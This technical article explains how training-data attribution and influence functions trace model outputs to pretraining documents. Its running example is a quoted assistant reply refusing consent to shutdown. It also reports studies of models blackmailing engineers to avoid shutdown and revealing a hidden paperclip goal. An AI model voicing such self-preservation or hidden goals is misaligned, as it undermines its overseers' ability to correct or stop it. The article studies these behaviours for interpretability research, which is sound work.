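# Tracing value-laden model outputs to pretraining documents with training-data attribution

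## What it means to trace a value-laden answer to training documents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training set contributed to a particular output. Researchers apply it to facts, arithmetic and value-laden outputs, which express a moral judgment, a preference or a goal, including a wish to go on existing.

One such answer comes from a research assistant built at Anthropic. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and that its operators had to shut it down but needed its consent first. The assistant replied that this was unfortunate news, that it enjoyed living and learning, and that it would like to continue for as long as possible. It said, "I do not consent to being shut down." *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reproduces the exchange and investigates which training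 texts influenced the answer.

Nobody thought this assistant could stop its operators, but in the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse gave another reason for wanting an explanation. Whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so a wish that appears early in a long chain of reasoning can shape what the model does much later, when it may have the means to act.

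### From documents to an answer

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first phase, developers adjust the parameters so that the model better predicts each next token in an enormous corpus of web pages, books, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the pretrained model to an author who can write any of the characters that appear in the corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters again, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", until the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer.

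Gradients determine these adjustments. A document's gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the model's prediction error on that document would change if the parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error on a batch of documents, then repeats this with the next batch. The steps add up in the same parameters, with no record of what each document contributed, so attribution has to reconstruct those contributions.

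The quantity to explain is the probability of the answer, or completion. This is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny as the completion gets longer, so researchers use its logarithm. A three-token completion with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. The query consists of the prompt and the completion, but only the completion counts towards the log-probability.

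Under the usual definition, a document's contribution is how much the log-probability would have changed if the developers had left the document out or added another copy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) similarly defines influence as the expected change in the model's error on a target text between training sets that include the document and training sets that exclude it. The direct way to measure this kind of effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, retraining and comparing the results. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats this method as the conceptual gold standard.

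Retraining the model to check each document takes too much computation to be practical for a large corpus. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and these models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, checking a thousand documents one at a time would take 20 million chip-hours. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of retraining. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients and the curvature of the training error to compute an influence score, which is the estimated change in the answer's log-probability, in nats, from adding one more copy of the document.

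The model that researchers analyze also differs from the assistant that gave the answer. Grosse and colleagues computed their scores on pretrained models without post-training, all of them smaller than the model behind the assistant. They say the scores bear on how the model learned to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, but don't explain why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another. This is a major limitation for moral answers, because developers use post-training to shape this kind of reply.

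### Copying, imitation and reasoning

The simplest explanation is that the model copied, stitching together pieces of a few passages in the corpus that contain a refusal much like this one. (Critics who think language models generally work this way call them "stochastic parrots".) Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that if the model did copy, the top-ranked documents should express nearly the same thoughts. Influence scans can detect at least the blatant cases. When Grosse and colleagues used the opening line of *Anna Karenina* as a query, the hundred most influential passages all contained near-identical text.

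Imitation is a looser relation. The model has learned how an artificial mind or a frightened person clinging to life talks from many texts, none of them close to the answer in wording. Marks and colleagues hold a version of this view. They name the Terminator and HAL 9000, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models that an AI character can draw on. They also began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway aim in writing about AI risk. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that particular goal; a familiar character from pretraining explains it better. If an answer is an imitation, the top-ranked documents should resemble it in subject, mood or type of character but share few of its words. In Anthropic's study, the scan for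 the largest of the four models found roughly this for the shutdown reply.

It may also be that no text supplied the answer. The model might have learned how goals and plans work from its training data as a whole, and refused because an assistant that no longer runs can achieve nothing. It is less obvious how the ranking should look in that case. Grosse and colleagues would expect training passages about complex plans. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which studied arithmetic and not values, offers a more exact criterion. A model that retrieves an answer should rely on a few specific documents, while a model that applies a general procedure should draw a little from each of very many, and from largely the same ones whenever a question calls for the same procedure. Comparing the rankings for different queries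 tests for this overlap.

Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. A near-verbatim match at the top of the list is good evidence of copying, but a lack of planning documents is only weak evidence against reasoning. Grosse and colleagues concede that if the model drew a skill from a great many examples, none of them might rank near the top. Some documents also fit two explanations. If an essay on why any machine with a goal would resist shutdown scores highly, the model could have repeated its conclusion or learned its argument, and the score does not show which. Even good evidence of imitation would not settle whether the model has sources of goal-directed behaviour outside the character it plays, a question that Marks and colleagues leave open.

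### Few sources or many

Anthropic framed the matter as whether a typical response splices together a handful of training examples or draws on millions. Influence is concentrated if it comes mostly from a few documents, and diffuse if very many documents each contribute a little. The two words sound like the ends of a single scale, but they run together four questions:

- How large is the largest single influence, in nats?
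- What share of the total influence do the top documents hold?
- Do the influential documents have a theme or a genre in common?
- Does the answer change if someone removes them and trains the model again?

A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million documents, including a thousand stories in which a robot begs for its life, and the model refuses to consent to shutdown. An influence scan gives each story a score of 0.004 nats, and the positive scores of all the other documents total 4 nats.

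The largest single influence is then negligible, since one more copy of a story would make the refusal only 0.4 percent more likely, and the top ten documents hold just half a percent of the total influence. But the thousand stories, which all tell the same tale, together hold half of the total while making up a hundredth of a percent of the corpus, so the influence looks diffuse only when documents are considered one at a time. Deleting all thousand may well eliminate the refusal, even though deleting any one would have no noticeable effect. Adding up their scores predicts that the refusal's log-probability would fall by 4 nats, making it about 55 times less likely. The real drop could be much greater, since each story may score low only because the other 999 are in the corpus.

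*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works out the extreme case of this. Suppose a group contains *m* interchangeable documents, any one of which is enough to teach the model everything the group can. If *m* is at least two, removing a single document changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, even though removing the whole group would lose all of its value. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids these zeros. It adds the documents in random order and credits each with what it contributes on average when added. Only the first document added from the group contributes anything, and each has a 1/*m* chance of being first, so each gets the group's value divided by *m*. If the robot stories were interchangeable in this way, each would get a thousandth of their combined value.

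Summed scores can also be too high. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* explains that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential alone, while adding both does about as much as adding one, so summing their scores counts the overlap twice. Whether the total is too low or too high depends on what else was in the training set when each document was scored.

The *Anna Karenina* query shows the same split with real scores. The top passages reproduced the line, a very clear sign of the source, yet the highest score was 0.009 nats. For a passage of the Gettysburg Address, which the models had also plainly memorised, it was 0.452, fifty times as much. The *Anna Karenina* score is most likely so low because the novel's first sentence appears in so many places that the model already completes it with near certainty, and one more copy adds almost nothing. Length probably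 matters too, since a longer completion can gain more nats. Ruis and colleagues allow for this by dividing each score by the completion's information content (its negative log-probability) before comparing queries.

### Why it matters how many there are

If the refusal rested on a few documents, a developer who disliked it could delete them. A theme that runs through thousands of documents is harder to remove, though a developer can try to filter it out. Tice and colleagues tried this with the whole subject of AI. Their blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. After they replaced those documents with other text, the model chose the misaligned one of two actions on 31 percent of test questions, down from 45 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The figure fell to 9 percent when they instead left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents about well-behaved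 AI systems, which made up about one percent of the data. If an answer draws on everything that a model has read about people wanting things, no filter could remove its sources and leave a usable corpus.

In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies have blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to gaps in its safety training. They argue that where that training gave no guidance, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Their evidence comes from changing the training and watching the behaviour change, so it suggests a genre as the source but doesn't identify particular texts.

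Identifying the training texts behind an answer requires access to the corpus. Grosse and colleagues used Anthropic's data, and Ruis and colleagues used data from Cohere, another developer. Outside researchers can read neither dataset, so they depend on open-data models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, whose developers publish the training text as well as the parameters.

Without such a model, researchers have to search a substitute corpus. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for the pretraining roots of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. The corpora of the models it studied were not public, so the researchers searched an open corpus from the OLMo team. They could identify the kind of text that may have shaped the behaviour, but they could not tell whether the models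 had trained on the documents they found.

A recent rerun of the shutdown question has a similar gap. *STRIDE* (2026) introduces a newer attribution method and tests it on models including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, fine-tuned on a public corpus called ClimbMix. This model also declined to consent. *Supplementary Material for STRIDE* lists an essay comparing a lovelorn chatbot to Frankenstein's creature as the most influential document, followed by advice on whether to choose a partner of one's own nationality. But the search covered only ClimbMix, not the data from Alibaba's original pretraining, from which Qwen may have learned about shutdown.

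## How influence scores are computed and what they estimate

Researchers can calculate influence scores without retraining the model because a small change in the training data shifts the best-fitting parameters only slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of that shift. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

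### Deriving the score

Take a training set of N documents, and suppose that training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

L(zᵢ, θ) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on document zᵢ. For a language model, it is minus the log-probability of the document's text. Now give one document z some extra weight ε, and minimise this instead:

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

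Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as removing z. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the weighted loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

As ε changes, the parameters have to move in a way that keeps this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the rate at which they move:

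H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the parameter change in steep directions, where it would sharply raise the loss on other documents, and enlarges it in flat ones.

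The last step goes from the parameters to the answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The influence score is the negative of the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient. Multiplying the score by 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, gives the predicted change from adding one more copy of the document to the training data.

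The formula has a minus sign because f is a log-probability, which rises as the model improves, while L is a loss, which falls. With this convention, a positive score means that adding another copy of the document would make the answer more likely, and removing the document would make it less likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the query's loss and no minus sign, which gives the same score. Koh and Liang's original version gives the change in the query's loss when a document gains weight, so helpful documents have negative scores.

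### A worked example

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the three points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), using half the squared error as the loss. The best θ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 8/6, or about 1.333. At x = 3 the model predicts 4. How much would a second copy of (1, 3) change that prediction?

- The document's gradient: at x = 1 the model predicts 1.333, which is 1.667 too low. The gradient of the loss on this point is −1.667.
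- The curvature: the second derivative of the average loss is the average of x², which is 6/3 = 2.
- The query's gradient: the prediction at x = 3 is 3θ, so it rises by 3 for each unit of θ.

The influence is −3 × (1/2) × (−1.667) = 2.5. Dividing by the three training points gives an estimated change of +0.833.

Refitting with the extra copy gives θ = 11/7 and a prediction of 4.714, so the true change is +0.714. If the point is removed instead, the estimated change is −0.833. Refitting without it gives θ = 1 and a prediction of 3, so the true change is −1.0.

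The estimate has the right sign both times, but it is too large for the addition and too small for the removal. All three magnitudes are 5 divided by a sum of x². The influence function uses the original sum, 6, whereas adding the point raises the sum to 7 and removing it lowers the sum to 5. The error arises because the formula holds the curvature fixed while the data change. In a corpus of millions of documents, one document barely affects the curvature, so this error almost disappears. It matters again when someone uses the scores to predict the effect of removing a large group of documents.

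The other two points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), have scores of −0.167 and −0.667. The three scores add up to zero, as they always do at a true minimum, because the gradients of the training examples cancel out there. A document's share of the "total influence" therefore makes sense only as a share of the positive scores.

### Approximating the curvature of a large model

The derivation requires a single best set of parameters and a training run that reached it. Large networks meet neither condition, because many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have directions with no curvature, which makes it impossible to invert, or with negative curvature, which makes the result meaningless.

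Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Hessian of a simplified model whose outputs change linearly with its parameters. G never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds the same small amount of curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse. In the worked example the model is already linear, so G and H are both 2. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, which would lower the example's estimate from 0.833 to 0.758. In a model with many parameters, damping has little effect on steep directions but strongly limits movement in flat ones.

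The curvature matrix is also too large to build for a large model. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Before 2023, researchers usually avoided building it by using LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the query's gradient through repeated small corrections. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

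EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues use, builds a compressed version of the curvature matrix once and reuses it for every query. It treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight at one token is the product of two numbers, the activation coming into the weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. EK-FAC summarises the activations in a matrix A, which describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the output gradients in a matrix S, which describes how those gradients vary together. The Kronecker product of A and S approximates the layer's whole curvature matrix.

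A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. A has only 1 million entries and S has 16 million, and inverting them separately is enough to invert their combination.

The method described so far is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It assumes that the inputs and output gradients are independent, which is not quite true. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the directions given by A and S but remeasures the actual curvature along each one. The correction matters in transformer language models because every token in a passage passes through the same weights. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then compute the correction from gradients summed over the whole passage.

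Their scores rely on two further shortcuts. First, the scores cover only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These make up most of the parameters, but the scores leave out any influence that runs through the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Second, for the 52-billion-parameter model, they split A and S into two blocks each to save memory. On a smaller model, this split only slightly lowered agreement with the unsplit version.

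EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each score is a sum over layers. The score can be broken down further by token, but this breakdown is hard to interpret because the gradient at any token also depends on the text before and after it. It did show that passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues marked these passages as spurious and usually left them out of their examples, though they do not know whether such scores are errors or real influence.

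### Searching the corpus

Once the curvature matrix is ready, each query requires one calculation, which multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse of the matrix. Each document's score is the dot product of the result and the document's own gradient. Computing the document gradients therefore takes the most compute. Doing so for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and repeating it for each query would multiply that amount by the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

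One way to reduce the number of influence scores to compute is to filter passages by keyword. TF-IDF, a standard search engine technique, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. For each query, the researchers computed influence scores only for the 10,000 highest-ranked 512-token passages.

The TF-IDF filter biases the results toward passages that share words with the query. A story about a castaway struggling to survive might never mention consent or shutting anything down, and the filter would discard it however much the model had learned from it. The filter is most likely to discard the texts that would point to imitation or abstract reasoning, but it would almost certainly keep a near-copy of the answer. Finding no near-copies in a filtered search is therefore good evidence against copying, while finding only texts with overlapping words is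 little evidence for or against imitation or abstract reasoning. The filter also makes it harder to compare queries, since two lists of influential passages may differ only because the filter chose different candidates.

The other way is query batching. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so the researchers can compute it once and compare it with dozens of queries before discarding it. They must hold all the query gradients in memory, and each is nearly as large as the model, so Grosse and colleagues stored compressed versions (rank-32 approximations), which changed the scores very little. This let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning 5 million would be enough to find ten passages as influential as the top ten from the filtered search. The scan covered only a fraction of the corpus, so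 they may have missed more influential passages.

### TrackStar and gradient similarity

Some methods use less compute by dropping most of the curvature calculation and comparing gradients more or less directly. The simplest takes the dot product of the document's gradient and the query's. This is the influence formula with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Gradient cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so only their directions count.

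A hypothetical model with two parameters shows what each correction does. The first parameter affects nearly every document, so the corpus constrains it tightly, with a curvature of 100. The second has a curvature of 1. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is (1, 1), so raising either parameter makes the answer more likely. The gradient is (10, 0) for document A's log-probability and (0, 2) for document B's.

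| Method | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 2 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity after curvature correction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Influence function, before dividing by N | 0.10 | 2.00 |

The dot product scores A higher because A has a large gradient. Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size, so A and B tie. When curvature is included, B scores far higher, because the rest of the corpus constrains the first parameter so tightly that A would barely move it.

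TrackStar follows the third row of the table. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed it to search an entire pretraining corpus without filtering. They process the gradient of each document, and of each query, in four steps:

1. They divide each parameter's gradient by its typical size. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training, already keeps a running estimate of this, so the correction costs almost nothing.
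2. They compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves the angles between gradients.
3. They correct for curvature in the compressed space, using a matrix that records how the compressed gradients vary together.
4. They scale the result to length one.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Since a document's compressed gradient does not depend on the query, researchers can store it and reuse it for queries they write later. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, the stored gradients of all 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

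Scaling to length one was essential, because without it long and irrelevant passages tended to fill the top of the list. Chang and colleagues tested the rankings by training the model for one more step on a top-ranked passage and measuring the change in the probability of the target answer. For factual queries, the average gain was 2.11% with TrackStar, 1.95% without the third step, and only 0.04% without the third step or the scaling. But a scaled score is no longer an estimate in nats, so adding up TrackStar scores cannot predict what removing a thousand documents would do. Scaling also favours very short texts, in which a single mention of a name can make up most of the gradient. In tests on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top passages were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date.

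TrackStar's curvature correction also needs care with moral questions. Chang and colleagues build its matrix partly from the gradients of the queries themselves, which plays down whatever the queries have in common. With factual questions, this removes the effect of a shared template such as "is located in the following country". If every query in a set were a refusal to be shut down, it would also play down the theme of refusal that the researchers were looking for.

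Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. If the influence formula uses the query's loss instead of its log-probability, swapping the document and the query doesn't change the result. So they train one copy of the model briefly on the generated answer, train another away from it, and look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. On small models they trained themselves, TrackStar did barely better than choosing passages at random. Ten TrackStar passages shifted the probability of a Wikipedia-style answer by 8.9 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for ten random passages and 77.7 percent for ten from their own method. However, they ran TrackStar without the part of the matrix that comes from the queries, and their measure ignores the direction of the shift,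 so it can't distinguish a text that encourages a refusal from one that discourages it.

Better curvature estimates seem to help. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the methods on pretraining data. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences were among those removed. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

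Results varied widely by subject, even for the better methods. Up to 86 percent of the top sentences contained the construction being tested for quantifiers after "there is" and "there are", compared with 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35 percent for facts. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant, like "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". The researchers deliberately chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples. A model's attitude to being shut down is much harder to isolate in this way, so these figures may well be optimistic for value-laden outputs.

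### The objection from retraining

The main objection to influence functions is that, in deep networks, the scores often fail to predict the effect of removing an example and retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested this on networks of increasing size.

"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" compares influence estimates with the results of retraining. The first test used flower measurements and a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In a similar network, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when the hidden layer was widened from 8 units to 50. For images of handwritten digits, the correlation on the test image that each network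 handled worst was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both of the test images tried.

These numbers are bad, but the retraining on ImageNet was itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the complete training set, its loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million. They suggest removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

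*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions still performs poorly in practice.

### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They trace the mismatch to five sources:

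- **Starting point.** Retraining from random parameters can end at a quite different solution, while an influence function describes only the neighbourhood of the trained model.
- **Damping.** The damping term keeps the parameters close to their current values, and ordinary training has no such restraint.
- **Unfinished training.** If the model had not reached a minimum, retraining it without a document also gives it more training on everything else.
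- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves, as in the worked example.
- **Inversion.** Algorithms such as LiSSA find the inverse only approximately.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the mismatch in all the tasks studied. These included a small transformer trained on newspaper text, where unfinished training mattered most. Only linearisation and inversion are errors of calculation, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller.

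So what would an influence function estimate if there were no such errors? Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Start from the finished model and adjust its parameters to make one document slightly more likely. While doing so, keep its predictions on the training data close to what they already are, and keep the parameters themselves close to their current values. The PBRF describes how the parameters move as the document's weight increases. In symbols, with θₛ for the finished model's parameters, it is the θ that minimises:

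(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. Because the reference is the model's own prediction, not the correct answer, the finished model is already the best solution when ε is zero, even if its training stopped early. The result therefore excludes the effect of extra training. Differentiating this expression as before gives −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ). The Gauss-Newton matrix and the damping follow directly from the definition and are not just computational conveniences. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the modified formula as the exact influence on a different object, rather than an approximation.

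Bae and colleagues trained five networks on handwritten digits, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three candidates for the true change. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
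| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement with the PBRF is strong, though the order of the examples matched less well in some networks. LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52, which matters because most users of these methods look at a ranked list.

Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores are still useful when they accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining, because most applications don't depend on that exact result. For instance, someone looking for mislabelled images only needs the suspicious ones to stand out. Retraining also has problems as a standard. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that its results depend heavily on randomness in training, and that removing single examples misses the effects of groups.

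A developer tracing a value-laden output, such as a model's refusal to be shut down, wants to know which texts caused it and what would have happened without them. The PBRF instead identifies the texts that would push the finished model further in that direction. These may often be the same texts, but they differ when the model learned something early and thoroughly, because the texts that taught it produce very small gradients by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why their method found fewer relevant passages for very common facts than for moderately common ones. Grosse and colleagues measure how well their scores match the PBRF but explicitly leave open how well the PBRF captures what they want to understand about training.

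### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues made this comparison first on small networks, using two regression and three image datasets, and then on a language model with 810 million parameters. Each time they chose 500 training examples, estimated their influence, and calculated how well the estimates correlated with the PBRF. For the language model they used five queries. One was the shutdown reply, and another was an imagined superintelligent agent's plan to make as many paperclips as possible. Two others concerned inflation and the Canadian prime minister, and the fifth was labelled "bullet".

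In every test, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, with far less computation when there were several queries. Both agreed with it better than the plain dot product of gradients did. The top-ranked passages also differed when the researchers scored 100,000 passages for the shutdown reply with the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC's first choice was a talk about the Spartans at Thermopylae that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply. The dot product ranked a video tutorial on a craft project first, with no visible connection to the reply. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 for the dot product.

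This is good evidence that EK-FAC is a sound approximation, but the evidence is limited. The researchers could compute the PBRF only approximately for a model of this size, by running many steps of an optimizer. They report an average over the five queries, so the accuracy for the shutdown reply alone is unknown. They also did not repeat the test on their three larger models, including the 52-billion-parameter one, whose results matter most for the question of imitation.

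### What a local estimate misses

Both the PBRF and the influence function describe small movements around the finished model, but some of the most important changes during training are neither small nor local. A well-known example is the formation of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Forming one requires changing several weight matrices together, because changing only one achieves little. Grosse and colleagues say that the Gauss-Newton matrix inherently cannot represent this kind of learning, because it treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. For the same reason, they expect their scores to miss large-scale reorganisations of what a model has learned.

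Influence scores can be far off even for a model with two parameters. Suppose the model predicts y = abx, and both a and b start close to zero. Training on a set of examples where y = x gradually increases both until ab = 1. The model then fits each example perfectly, so the examples' gradients and influence scores are all zero. The scores sum to zero, which implies that removing the whole set would change nothing. But without those examples, a and b would have stayed near zero, and the model would never have learned that y = x.

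Fine-tuning raises a related difficulty. A model has far more parameters than it needs to fit a small set of fine-tuning examples, so many solutions would fit them. The solution it reaches depends on the path the optimizer takes and on what the model learned in pretraining. Grosse and colleagues note that current influence functions do not model this dependence.

Nobody knows whether a preference such as not wanting to be shut down forms gradually, through many small adjustments, or through a reorganisation like the one that produces an induction head. If it forms through a reorganisation, the texts that triggered it could have scores close to zero, and the top-ranked texts would be only those that still reinforce the preference at the end of training.

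## Influence scans of answers about shutdown, goals and harmful trades

Most of the direct evidence about which pretraining documents influence an AI's talk of survival and goals comes from one study, which Grosse and colleagues published in August 2023. They were the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million or more parameters, and several of their queries were replies in which an assistant talked about itself. Their models are now old, and even the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was far smaller than the leading models of 2023.

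The influence scans covered four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each query, they ranked at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) each.

The study lists six role-playing queries and reproduces top-ranked passages for four of them. In these four, the assistant refuses to be shut down, plans to make paperclips, says it wants power, and rejects a deal that would trade harm for helpfulness. The assistant does not judge an everyday moral question, such as whether to break a promise, in any of the six. Its reply about the trade is the closest to a moral argument.

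### The refusal to be shut down

In the shutdown reply, the assistant said it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". With the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages for this reply all share short strings of words like this with the query, but little or nothing else. The top passage is a history of the Anglican Church in America after independence, which mentions churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". The next is a news report about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". Further down are an attack on stock market colleges that "want to continue existing" and a page of spam comments about cannabis oil.

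For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage comes from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001*. The crew is about to leave the computer HAL behind. HAL says that it enjoys working with human beings, and a crew member, whose hand is never far from the cutoff switch, thinks that HAL is lonely. Grosse and colleagues describe HAL as pleading with the crew to stay. This slightly overstates the printed passage, in which HAL only regrets that they can't stay and asks why. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse is more careful, saying that HAL isn't trying to prevent a shutdown but does express humanlike feelings such as loneliness.

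In the next passage, which involves no machine, a man lies in the desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake, and expects to die there. He then drinks some wiper fluid and tries to speak. When the researchers broke down the passage's score by the words the model had to predict, "monster" and "anything to drink" stood out.

They also single out a monologue about chronic illness, in which Body, Brain, Depression and Bowels argue through a painful day. Depression asks whether they could just stop breathing, and the writer ends by saying that he or she always makes it through. This passage came from the keyword-filtered search, so it has no rank in the unfiltered results.

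These three passages make the influence look more uniform than it is. The study also prints the whole top ten from the unfiltered scan:

| Passage | Apparent link to the reply |
|---|---|
| HAL's farewell | A humanlike machine parting from its crew |
| A man dying of thirst in a desert | The wish to survive |
| Geometric shapes discussing a one-dimensional world | None, apart from talk of what it takes to "exist" |
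| A polemic about a US intelligence report on jihadists | The words "the continuation of" |
| A script of stock chatbot replies about hate, fear and anger | A machine talking about its feelings |
| An alien deciding whether humans may "continue existing" | A threat to existence, and a shared phrase |
| A home assistant that locks its owner in and freezes his bank cards | A machine overriding a person |
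| A car dealership that loses a truck to a bankrupt customer | None |
| A forum thread featuring a visiting machine intelligence | A machine discussing copies of itself and its "continued function" |
| An argument that nobody can be forced to donate bone marrow or a uterus | Consent |

Four of the ten passages involve an artificial mind, and one of those is a data file, not a story. Grosse and colleagues' statement that the influential passages for this query "largely consist of science fiction" about lifelike AIs is therefore generous as a description of these ten. Two more are about survival, one is about consent, and the other three have no real connection in theme. Shared wording still matters. The reply says that the assistant's existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment", which is probably why the polemic about jihadists is on the list. By contrast, nothing in the small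 model's top ten concerns a machine facing shutdown or a person struggling to survive.

### Paperclips and superintelligence

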